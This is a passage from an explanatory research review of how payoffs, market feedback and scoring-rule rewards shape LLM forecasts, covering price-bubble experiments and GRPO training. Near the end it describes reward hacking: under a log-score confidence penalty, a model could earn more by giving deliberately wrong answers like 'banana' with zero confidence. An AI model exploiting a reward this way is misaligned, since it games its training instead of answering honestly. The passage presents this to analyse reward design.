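All five differences between the highest and lowest of the ten rates were larger than chance could plausibly explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at the standard scale. Qwen cooperated slightly less as the penalties grew, and Claude's cooperation fell at some of the smaller scales before recovering. Because the models' cooperation rates moved in different directions, their average changed by only 15.4 points.

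The scale of the penalties also changed how models responded to personality instructions. When no penalty was above 1, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after reading that they were selfish than after reading that they were cooperative. At larger scales, both models cooperated more after reading that they were cooperative. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process fractions differently from familiar whole numbers, or that the story and personality instructions matter more when the penalties look small. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

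A forecasting agent may therefore not treat 1,300 points and one guilder as the same reward. But the prisoner's dilemma also involves guessing what an opponent will do, and a forecaster might be less sensitive to units in a task with a single correct calculation.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, kept the reward amounts the same but changed what the rewards stood for. They asked nine models to choose between a fixed number of tokens (here, units of reward) and a coin flip worth 10 tokens on average. They varied the fixed amount to find the point at which each model switched from the coin flip to the safe option. In some versions, the tokens had no further meaning. In others, more tokens would bring extra computing power, stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, or money for a person at $10 per token.

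Adding a consequence reliably changed the models' choices in 20 of 42 usable comparisons, and 18 of those changes were towards the safe option. When the tokens stood for money for a person, Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept 0.67 fewer tokens to avoid the coin flip, and Claude Sonnet 5 would accept 0.25 fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of the consequences. The researchers count the other eight models as responsive, although Qwen3 8B's choices about computing power and steering were too inconsistent to give a valid switching point.

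Larger sums had a similar effect in a separate test, where the coin flip was worth between $10 and $10 million on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% to 24%. Unlike caution caused by a change of units, this caution may be sensible, since losing a fortune can hurt a person more than winning one helps. None of these experiments tested whether the same caution pulls probability forecasts towards 50%.

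Newer models came closer to maximizing the average number of tokens when the stakes were abstract. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value. Older OpenAI models also came closer to maximizing the average when they could see all the options together or reason before answering. These patterns fit the idea that a model can use a payoff as information, but has to calculate the expected value first. They also suggest that current models might handle stated penalties better than the mostly 2025 models studied by Wang, Zhou and colleagues.

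### Explaining the incentives to people

People, too, can report less accurately after learning how their payment works. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested this with a scoring rule that pays in chances of winning a prize, so that risk aversion should not distort the reports. The researchers knew what an honest answer would be because they told participants the odds of an event and asked them to report its probability.

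Participants who received the full details of the payments gave more false reports than those who did not. In an earlier version of the work, the error rate with full details was above 40%, and only 15% of participants reported the truth consistently. The false reports tended to be too close to 50%. When participants chose directly among the rule's payments instead of reporting a belief, most also failed to pick the theoretically best one.

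A calculation with the Brier version of this rule shows why reports closer to 50% may look attractive. Suppose someone knows that an event has a 20% chance. An honest report gives her a 96% chance of the prize if the event doesn't happen and 36% if it does. Reporting 30% lowers the first figure by 5 percentage points and raises the second by 15, but the first case is four times as likely, so her overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. Participants who compared the two changes without weighting them by probability would shade their reports towards 50%.

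The forecasts in Schoenegger and colleagues' study moved slightly the other way after the description of the Brier score, from an average of 13.4 points away from 50% to 14.8. Nobody knew what probabilities the models had arrived at beforehand, so this doesn't show that they were more honest than people. The design used with people would solve this problem for models too. An experimenter could tell a model that an event has a 20% chance, ask for the event's probability with and without the payment details, and count any answer other than 20% as a distortion.

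## Market experiments with forecasters paid by error

A learning-to-forecast experiment is a laboratory market in which participants only forecast prices and earn points for accuracy. Their forecasts together determine the price, so they can affect the outcome they predict, unlike a model that forecasts whether something will happen in December 2024. The market runs for many rounds, so a forecaster who earns little in one round can try something else in the next.

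### How a market runs

In the market that Saxena and colleagues simulated, six agents each advise a pension fund that can put its money in a bank account or in a stock. The bank pays 5% interest per period, and the stock pays an average dividend of 3 guilders. The agents forecast the stock price two periods ahead of the last price they know, for 50 periods. Period 10, for example, has four steps:

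1. Each agent receives the instructions with the full earnings table, a list of prices up to period 9 next to its own forecasts, its latest earnings and its total earnings.
2. The agent writes a short justification and then its forecast for period 11.
3. A program averages the six forecasts for period 11 and calculates the price for period 10 from them.
4. The program compares this price with the forecast each agent made for period 10 one round earlier, and awards points for that forecast.

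If $\bar p^{\,e}_{t+1}$ is the average forecast for the next period, the price is

$$p_t=\frac{\bar p^{\,e}_{t+1}+3}{1.05}.$$

This is what the stock is worth today to an investor who expects to collect a dividend of 3, sell at the average forecast, and earn the same 5% that the bank pays. The price can stay constant with correct forecasts only at 60, where the dividend of 3 is exactly 5% of the price. This is the fundamental price, the value of the dividends alone.

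The agents know the interest rate and the average dividend, so they could calculate the 60 by dividing the dividend of 3 by the rate of 0.05. They don't know the price equation, the number of other forecasters or anyone else's forecasts, but they know from the instructions that a higher forecast makes their fund buy more stock. The highest allowed forecast is 1,000, and an agent learns of this limit only if it tries to exceed it.

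### What the table leaves unpaid

If all six agents forecast 100 in every period, the price is 98.1. Each agent misses by 1.9 and earns 1,204 of the possible 1,300 points, even though the stock is worth 60. The table below shows what happens if some of them forecast 60 in every period instead.

| Forecasts | Price | Points for forecasting 100 | Points for forecasting 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 100 | 98.1 | 1,204 | – |
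| Five at 100, one at 60 | 91.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Three at 100, three at 60 | 79.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One at 100, five at 60 | 66.3 | 0 | 230 |
| Six at 60 | 60.0 | – | 1,300 |

If five agents forecast 100 and the sixth switches to 60, the sixth misses the price by almost 32 and earns nothing. It also lowers the price enough that the other five earn nothing. Its best forecast in that situation is about 97.7. Even when five of the six have moved to 60, those five earn only 230 points each, because the remaining agent's forecast keeps the price above 60. All six would earn more at 60, but only 96 points more each, and only if they moved together.

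When all six agents make the same constant forecast, their error is only one twenty-first of the distance between that forecast and 60. Their earnings would fall to zero only if they forecast 207 or more.

Agents can earn even more when the price rises. If all six agents expect the gap between the price and 60 to grow by 5% per period, it grows by exactly 5%, and all their forecasts are perfect. A price that starts at 70 then reaches about 175 after 50 periods, and every agent earns 1,300 points each period. Economists call this a rational bubble. It is profitable because the earnings table rewards agents for matching the price the group produces, almost regardless of whether that price makes sense.

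### When high forecasts lower the price

The importers' market from the start of this report works the other way round. If importers expect a high price, they import more, and the extra supply lowers the price. Economists call this negative feedback, and the stock market's self-reinforcing version positive feedback. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues simulated both, with agents advising traders instead of importers in the positive version. The agents forecast one period ahead, and apart from the small random noise the two price equations are

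$$p_t=\tfrac{20}{21}\left(\bar p^{\,e}_t+3\right)\quad\text{and}\quad p_t=\tfrac{20}{21}\left(123-\bar p^{\,e}_t\right),$$

the first for positive and the second for negative feedback. The fundamental price is 60 in both.

The same earnings formula penalizes a shared mistake far more under negative feedback than under positive feedback. If all six agents forecast 70, the price under positive feedback is 69.5, and each earns about 1,294 points. Under negative feedback the price is 50.5, and each earns nothing. Earnings fall to zero when the shared forecast is 3.6 away from 60 under negative feedback, compared with 147 away under positive feedback.

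People's behaviour in the original 2009 experiment fits this difference. Prices typically settled at 60 within ten periods under negative feedback, but they swung widely under positive feedback, and some of those markets never settled.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the broad contrast. With negative feedback, the price reached 60 in 10 to 15 periods with GPT-4 and in about 25 with GPT-3.5, whose oscillations sometimes grew before they died down. With positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings and did not settle, while GPT-4 quickly settled at a price slightly above 60. The payoff gives agents almost no reason to correct such a small error. At a shared forecast of 65, for example, each agent would lose about 1.5 points per period, much less than the average loss of 7 points from random noise.

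del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated how strongly each forecaster followed trends. In the positive-feedback markets, people added on average 0.67 of the latest price change to their forecasts, so a rise of 3 led them to expect a further rise of about 2. The estimates for GPT-4 were close to this and those for GPT-3.5 were higher. In the negative-feedback markets, neither people nor models showed a clear tendency to follow trends. People differed more from each other than copies of the same model did.

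These results held at three levels of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Memory, meaning how many of its own earlier messages and their reasoning an agent could see, mattered more. GPT-4 settled in both kinds of market when it could see at least three of these messages, but in neither when it could see only one. The agents always saw every past price and forecast, so a lack of price data can't explain the failure.

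Earnings had little to do with how one GPT-3.5 bubble ended. In period 39, an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5 and stopped the price from rising, even though it wrote that it expected the price "to rise further in the next period". Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the randomness of the model's output. The other agents lowered their forecasts over the next few periods, and the price fell until the end of the run.

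### Fifteen models with the full earnings table

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models from five developers, first in markets with six copies of the same model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental price, for at least three periods in a row. By this measure, people produced bubbles in five of the six markets in the original 2008 experiment, and five of the 15 models also produced them.

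| Forecasters | Markets | Share with a bubble | Average highest price | Periods from start to peak | Periods to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |

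The last two columns cover only markets with a bubble. Most of these bubbles grew faster than a rational bubble would, which suggests that the agents were extrapolating the trend. The exception was o3, with clear evidence of such growth in only one of six markets. Qwen3-14B's bubbles grew more than twice as fast as people's and took longer to deflate.

Another seven models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemma 3, produced no bubbles but still departed from rational expectations. Their average prices ranged from 4% below the fundamental price to 26% above it. The researchers also tested every agent for systematic errors by checking whether prices rose one for one with its forecasts and whether those forecasts were too high or too low on average. For each of the seven models, at least 79% of agents failed the test.

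The last three models kept the price at or very near 60. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time, Gemini-2.5-Flash almost always did, and GPT-5 Mini deviated only slightly. When all six copies of a model forecast 60 from the start, they earn the maximum, so these models had no reason to change their forecasts.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that ability and boldness separate these groups. They rated ability by averaging three published test scores in mathematics, science and expert knowledge. To rate boldness, they showed every model the same gently accelerating price series and asked for the next forecast. The models that formed bubbles mostly had middling ability and forecast steep rises. The most able models tended to calculate the 60, and the least able did not extrapolate sharply enough for a bubble to form. This is a rough pattern because it is based on only 15 models.

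### More reasoning, bigger bubbles

A test with Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without reasoning before it answers, gives stronger evidence about cause. With reasoning on, bubbles formed in all 20 markets. With reasoning off and everything else the same, none formed in 40 markets. The researchers then left reasoning off but asked the model to pay attention to accelerating trends, for instance by fitting a quadratic or exponential curve, and bubbles formed in 52% of 40 markets.

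If effort is measured in reasoning tokens, the agents that put in more effort made the price less stable and probably earned less. The test compared prices rather than points, but across the single-model markets, the average squared errors of models that formed bubbles were 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than those of models that did not. A single forecaster in a rising market may well benefit from extrapolating more cleverly, but when all six do it, they create a price path that none of them can forecast well once the price reverses.

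The original experiment dates from 2008, so the models' training data may also have included accounts of it. Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from, what its main result was and how high the bubbles rose. o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the paper, and Gemini-2.5-Flash gave its main finding without naming it. No model answered that the bubbles came close to 1,000, and most answers were between 100 and 300.

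All three models that kept the price near 60 therefore showed some sign of recognising the experiment. But o3 recognised it too and formed a bubble every time, while GPT-4.1's prices fluctuated around 60. Recognition alone doesn't determine what a model does. A model can also reach 60 without it, because the prompt contains both numbers needed for the calculation. Recognition still complicates any conclusion about the payoff, since a model may forecast 60 because that is the textbook answer rather than because it expects to earn the most that way.

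In a search for telltale words, o3's justifications contained the most. The word "laboratory" appeared 311 times in 1,800 of them, in passages about how to maximize earnings. So at least one model's explanations of its forecasts included earnings as a stated goal, but the forecasts might have been the same without the points.

### Higher earnings, less stable prices

Real markets would contain different models, so Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets, each with the same mix of six. Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think form bubbles on their own, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini hold the price near 60, and Gemma 3 and a small DeepSeek model do neither. Bubbles formed in 52% of these markets. In 12%, the first 25 periods were relatively calm and the large swings came only in the second half. In another 30%, no bubble formed and the price hardly moved.

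Two models that form bubbles can't raise the price to its usual highs unless other models raise their forecasts too. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price equation would have limited the price to about 657, even with the other four models forecasting the maximum of 1,000. Prices went well above 657, so at least one of the two must have raised its forecast above 60.

To see how GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash adapted, the researchers placed each in markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, first mixing the fundamental price with the trend. Gemini-3-Flash soon began predicting the other agents' forecasts in its justifications, and based its own forecast on those predictions.

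| Sixth agent | Its points per period | Average points of each Qwen agent | Periods from start to peak | Periods to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Gemini-3-Flash earned about two thirds more than GPT-5 Mini, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. It also made bubbles rise and burst faster than in markets with six Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini slowed the rise by more than two periods but earned less than the Qwen agents in the same market.

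The price equation explains why these go together. An agent that raises its forecast by 60 to follow the trend adds about 9.5 to the price, and the earnings table doesn't penalize it for that. An agent that holds back slows the bubble but earns less because its forecast is further from the price, and the table doesn't reward it for a stable price or for the other agents' earnings. The Qwen agents earned about 18 points less per period alongside Gemini-3-Flash than alongside GPT-5 Mini. The average over all six agents was still higher with Gemini-3-Flash, at about 412 points compared with 392, because Gemini-3-Flash itself earned so much more.

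A designer who cares about stability would therefore have to pay for something else, such as closeness to the fundamental price of 60. This is easy in a laboratory, where the designer knows that price, but it would no longer reward forecasting the market.

Two agents are too few to establish a general trade-off between earnings and stability. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage unrelated to its strategy, because its justifications sometimes mentioned the price equation, which was not in the prompt. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of familiarity with the experiment. Even Gemini-3-Flash earned less than half of the 1,300 points that an agent could have earned by predicting the Qwen agents perfectly.

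### Earnings or prices?

Saxena and colleagues interpret the switch to trend-following as a response to poor earnings. They compare it to a "heuristic switching" model, in which people choose among a few simple forecasting rules and move towards whichever has recently performed best. The order of events fits this model, since an agent that forecasts 60 while the price rises further above that level changes its method after its points fall to zero.

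But the agent also sees the prices. If the list shows a forecast of 60 next to a price of 90, the agent has enough reason to forecast higher, with or without points. The points are zero for any error above 7, so the agent can't learn from them how far to move or in which direction. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini must have taken the direction from the prices. The zeros could at most have prompted them to change something.

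Like del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Saxena and colleagues never changed or removed the payoff. They varied the temperature, the memory, the mix of models, Qwen3-14B's reasoning and the request to look for accelerating trends, but every agent received the same payoff table and reports of its earnings. The table therefore can't by itself explain why o3-mini produced bubbles and GPT-5 Mini did not. Some models may have responded to it more than others, but testing this would require markets without the table. The instructions also asked for forecasts "as accurate as possible", so even an agent that ignored the points would have had accuracy as its goal.

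Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues left out the earnings table and saw smaller bubbles, but the missing table may not be the cause. They also used older models, added noise to the price and asked for forecasts one period ahead instead of two. Any of these could account for the difference between the two studies.

A test could separate the two kinds of feedback by hiding the two lines about earnings while still showing the prices. The other five forecasters should follow a fixed rule. Otherwise, a small change in one agent's forecasts could alter the price path, and agents with and without earnings reports would soon be forecasting different prices.

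### Paying for trades as well as forecasts

A forecaster in these markets never owns the stock, so it loses nothing when the price is absurd, as long as it predicted that price. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) studied a market where agents own shares and can lose money by overpaying. The agents start with 100 units of cash and four shares, and trade for 30 periods. Each period, cash earns 5% and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. At the end, the experimenter redeems every share for 14, which is also its fundamental price. An agent that buys a share at 30 and holds it to the end loses 16 on the redemption.

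The agents also forecast the price for the current period and for 2, 5 and 10 periods ahead. Each forecast within 2.5 of the actual price earns a flat 5 units of cash. About 100 of these forecasts fall within the 30 periods, so an agent that got them all right would earn roughly 515. An agent that kept its opening cash and shares would end with about 674 on average, so the forecasts are a large part of what it can earn. But while the price stays between 12 and 16, an agent can earn the full amount by always answering 14.

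Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models from 2023 and 2024, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and 19 markets with people. The typical distance between the market price and 14 was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 4.2 for Grok-2 and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. The typical distance was about 21 for the average price in the human markets. Three more markets mixed the six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them and formed a bubble in the third, with a lower peak than people usually produce.

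Henning and colleagues conclude that most of the models also forecast more accurately than people. The average error for the current period was 0.04 for GPT-4o and 1.54 for people. But forecasts that are too high cancel out ones that are too low in this average, and a price that stays near 14 is much easier to forecast than a bubble. So the figures don't show that GPT-4o would have done better than people in the same market.

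The redemption value may have kept prices down by making it expensive to overpay, but people trading under the same rule still produced large bubbles. The choice of models may matter more. None of the six models had a built-in reasoning stage, although the prompt let them keep written plans and insights from one period to the next. Saxena and colleagues found no bubbles with GPT-4o mini or with Qwen3-14B when its reasoning was off, even though those models were paid only for their forecasts.

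### Forecasting demand without a market

In a market, an agent's errors depend on what the other agents do. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, by Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), includes a forecasting task without this dependence. The researchers repeated nine published experiments on business decisions with 11 models. In one experiment, the participant uses past demand for a product to forecast demand in the next period, and the forecasts don't affect demand.

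The experiment measures how far a forecaster moves her forecast towards the latest demand figure after an error. A value of 0 means she ignores the error, and 1 means she moves her forecast all the way to the latest figure. When demand varies randomly around a fixed level, the best value is 0. In the unstable version, where most changes in demand are permanent, the best value is 0.94.

| Forecaster | Stable demand | Unstable demand |
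|---|---|---|
| Best value | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Like people, all 11 models reacted too much to errors when demand was stable and too little when it was not. They reacted less than people in both cases, so in this task they were more rational than people only when demand was stable, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as more rational on average. When changes in demand were permanent, people came very close to the best value, while GPT-4 made only about a third of the necessary adjustment.

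Models can therefore adjust too slowly even when no other agent influences the outcome. In a market, slow adjustment might calm prices, but an agent would lose points whenever the price had really moved. The models' forecasts also varied less than people's, which fits del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' finding that copies of a model resemble each other more than people do. For LLaMA 3.3 70B, this difference accounted for more than 70% of the mismatch with human forecasts.

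The forecasting task did not vary the payoff, but one of the other eight experiments varied how the participant received and paid out money. In that experiment, a shopkeeper decides how many widgets to stock each day. People order more when they finance the stock themselves than when customers finance it. The original researchers attribute this to mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on where it comes from.

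Seven of the 11 models showed the same effect. LLaMA 3.3 70B ordered 9.2 widgets on average under the first arrangement and 7.9 under the second. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to explain its reasoning first, the averages rose to 10.0 and 9.5, which closed most of the gap.

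## Training experiments with scoring rules as rewards

In the experiments so far, a payoff could affect a forecast only through the prompt, whereas a training reward changes the model's weights.

### One step of training

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A program scores several forecasts for the same question, and a training update then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely.

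Suppose the event happened and the model's four forecasts were 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Training maximizes the reward, so the reward is the negative of the Brier score, which gives −0.49, −0.25, −0.16 and −0.04. Subtracting the average, −0.235, leaves −0.255, −0.015, +0.075 and +0.195. The update therefore favours 0.8 the most, even if 0.6 was the right probability. The honest forecast earns the highest average reward only over many questions.

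The update applies to the whole response, not only to the final number. If responses with longer reasoning or more searches tend to score better, the model learns to reason longer or search more.

### Five scoring rules, one model

Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B five times, each time with a different strictly proper scoring rule as the reward. They used 7,076 questions about news events for training and kept 965 for testing. One question was whether the March 2026 report would show a rise of at least 4% in US consumer prices. The model read summaries of news articles from before the forecast date and had no search tool. They prompted it for a well-calibrated forecast but did not mention the scoring rule, so a stated payoff can't explain the differences between the five versions.

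The experiments used the Brier and log scores and three less common rules: the spherical score and two beta scores. For a forecast of $p$, the spherical score is the probability given to what happened, divided by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. Beta(2,8) penalizes errors most heavily at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) does so near 0.5. Under Beta(8,8), reporting 0.6 for an event with a true probability of 0.5 lowers the average score over 200 times as much as reporting 0.15 for an event with a true probability of 0.05. Under the Brier score, both errors lower it by 0.01.

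The table shows the test results, based on five forecasts per question. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. The ranking column shows the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking | Average tokens |
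|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts. With the Brier reward, the Brier score fell by 0.0213 (95% interval 0.0118 to 0.0314). A forecaster who always answers 28.5% would score 0.204, and the drop roughly doubled the model's lead over that forecaster.

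The differences between the rules are much smaller. The Brier and log rewards led to Brier scores only 0.0005 apart. When the researchers used a single forecast per question instead of five, the model trained on Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score. Beta(8,8) came last among the rewards in both cases, perhaps because most of the events did not happen and this rule gives nearly the same score to different low probabilities.

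The choice of reward greatly changed response length, but models that wrote more did not forecast more accurately. The log reward shortened the average response by almost a third and the Brier reward lengthened it by almost two thirds, yet the two models forecast about equally well. If tokens measure effort, the choice of reward changed effort by a factor of seven, and the model with the longest responses improved the least. However, these models could only think longer about the same articles, and an agent that can look for new ones might benefit more from extra effort.

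### Bias, information and noise

Two models can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement into three parts:

- **Bias** is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall.
- **Information** is the part of the variation in the forecasts that is related to the outcomes.
- **Noise** is the part that is unrelated to them, such as different answers to the same question for no good reason.

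The next table shows how much each part improved the Brier score, as a percentage of the starting model's score. A negative number means the part got worse.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Lower bias accounts for more than half of the total improvement under every reward. After training, the models gave low probabilities much more often, which suits questions that mostly resolve to no. A model can learn to do this without understanding any single event better. Lowering all of the starting model's forecasts might have achieved some of the same improvement.

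The Brier and log rewards differ in the other two parts. The Brier reward made the forecasts more informative, while the log reward made them more consistent. A user who can ask the same question several times may prefer the Brier-trained model, since combining answers removes some of the noise. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's Brier score by 0.0038, compared with 0.0026 for the log-trained model.

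### Repeating the training

The main comparison has only one training run per rule, so the researchers also ran the Brier and log versions three times each. This time the log reward had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 compared with 0.1662. The difference between these averages is smaller than the spread among runs with the same reward, which ranged from 0.1638 to 0.1670 for log and from 0.1635 to 0.1682 for Brier.

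The log reward also had the lower average calibration error (0.043 compared with 0.066), although one of its three runs was no better than the Brier runs. It was clearer that the Brier-trained models again had more information and the log-trained models less noise. These two advantages seem to have cancelled out in the ranking measure, which had the same average for both rewards.

The researchers did not report token counts for the repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the Brier reward reliably leads to longer responses or did so by chance in one run. They also used the same learning rate and other settings for all five rules, although each rule might work best with its own.

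Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, and they built the questions with the company's software. The company has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of training works, but no obvious interest in which scoring rule performs best. The other two authors are academics at INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania.

### How an optimizer can undo a proper rule

Turtel and colleagues left out the division step of standard GRPO. The standard method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which puts all questions on a similar scale. For forecasts, this division can reverse the incentive of a proper scoring rule.

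Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6, and the model's two forecasts are 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows each forecast's Brier reward before and after the division.

| Outcome | Chance | 0.6, centred | 0.8, centred | 0.6, divided | 0.8, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.6 | −0.06 | +0.06 | −1 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 0.4 | +0.14 | −0.14 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

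Without the division, the honest forecast of 0.6 scores better on average than 0.8, because it scores slightly lower when the event happens and much higher when it doesn't. The division makes these two differences the same size, so all that matters is which forecast scores higher more often, and 0.8 does so 60% of the time.

In a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes. The higher forecast always earns the larger reward when the event happens, so after the division it does better on average whenever the true probability is above 0.5. A forecast of 0.99 would therefore beat one of 0.8, and training would keep pushing the model towards certainty.

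Larger groups don't solve the problem. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) derived in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that, when the group is large, the division shrinks the rewards more for the outcome under which they vary more. When the forecasts are above 0.5, the rewards vary more if the event does not happen, so the penalty for overconfidence shrinks the most.

Their formula gives a simple result when the forecasts lie close together around some value $m$. If the true probability is $p$, the update pushes the model towards a probability with odds of

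$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

With $p=0.6$ and forecasts near 0.6, these odds are $1.5\times1.5=2.25$, or a probability of 0.69. When the forecasts reach 0.69, the target moves to 0.77, and so on. The same formula holds for the Brier and log scores. The target stops moving only at the extremes, unless the true probability is exactly one half.

Bereket and Leskovec saw this with the log score as the reward. They simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and trained a minimal model that picked one of 99 probabilities. With the division, the trained model gave the highest possible probability to every category whose true probability was above 0.5 and the lowest to every category below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

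They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments, the share of predictions on the correct side of 50% was almost the same with and without the division, so a developer who checked only that share would have missed the calibration problem.

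Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, found the same pattern in a much larger model that searches for news before it forecasts. The division worsened both the Brier score and the log score, whichever one they used as the reward, and made the forecasts too extreme. The outcome the model rated most likely occurred about as often with the division as without it. In their theory, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another when a question has more than two possible outcomes.

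### Rewarding a correct answer and an honest confidence

Many models learn to reason through a simpler reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model loses nothing under this reward by guessing or by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state its confidence as well and subtracted a Brier penalty for it. If $q$ is the stated confidence and $p$ the probability that the answer is correct, the expected reward is

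$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when the model reports its confidence honestly, which leaves an expected reward of $p^2$. This is 1 for an answer that is certain to be right, 0.25 for one with an even chance of being right, and 0 for one that is certain to be wrong. The model therefore does best to give the answer most likely to be correct and state its true confidence in it.

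The log score doesn't work in place of the Brier score. An honest model would then expect to earn

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

With an even chance of being right, the expected reward is $0.5-0.69$, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states a confidence of zero. The model could therefore do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer to any question on which its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. For example, when asked for the capital of a country, it could answer "banana" with zero confidence.

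A larger reward for correct answers would shrink this range but not eliminate it, because the log score has no lower limit. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper rule with bounded scores can work if the reward puts enough weight on correctness.

They tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, mainly with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested the models on six other question sets.

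| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error. On mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with the correctness reward.

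The model trained only on correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as one would expect from a model that claims to be certain of every answer. It is a weak comparison because it was not trained to state its confidence. The separate confidence model is a stronger comparison and came close to the combined reward on HotpotQA, but it requires training and running a second large model.

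The experiment measured accuracy and calibration, not effort. The questions also had fixed answers, so the model was predicting whether its own answers were correct instead of forecasting events in the world.

### Learning from noisy outcomes

Unlike a correct answer to a HotpotQA question, a good forecast can look bad because of luck. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* tested how much this harms training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of a small Qwen model received a reward for coming close to the answer. For another version, the program drew yes or no at random, using the answer as the percentage chance of yes, and scored the model against the draw. A third version received a reward only for the correct format.

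After 512 examples, the first version solved about 75% of the problems and the third about 67.5%. The version trained on random draws averaged 65% over several runs, so on average the noisy reward was worse than no information about the answers. The thesis attributes this to luck in the draws, but the training also divided rewards by the standard deviation. As the formula above shows, this division pushes a model away from a correct answer of 60 and towards 100. In a note from October 2026, the author regrets keeping the division and accepts that it weakens the results.

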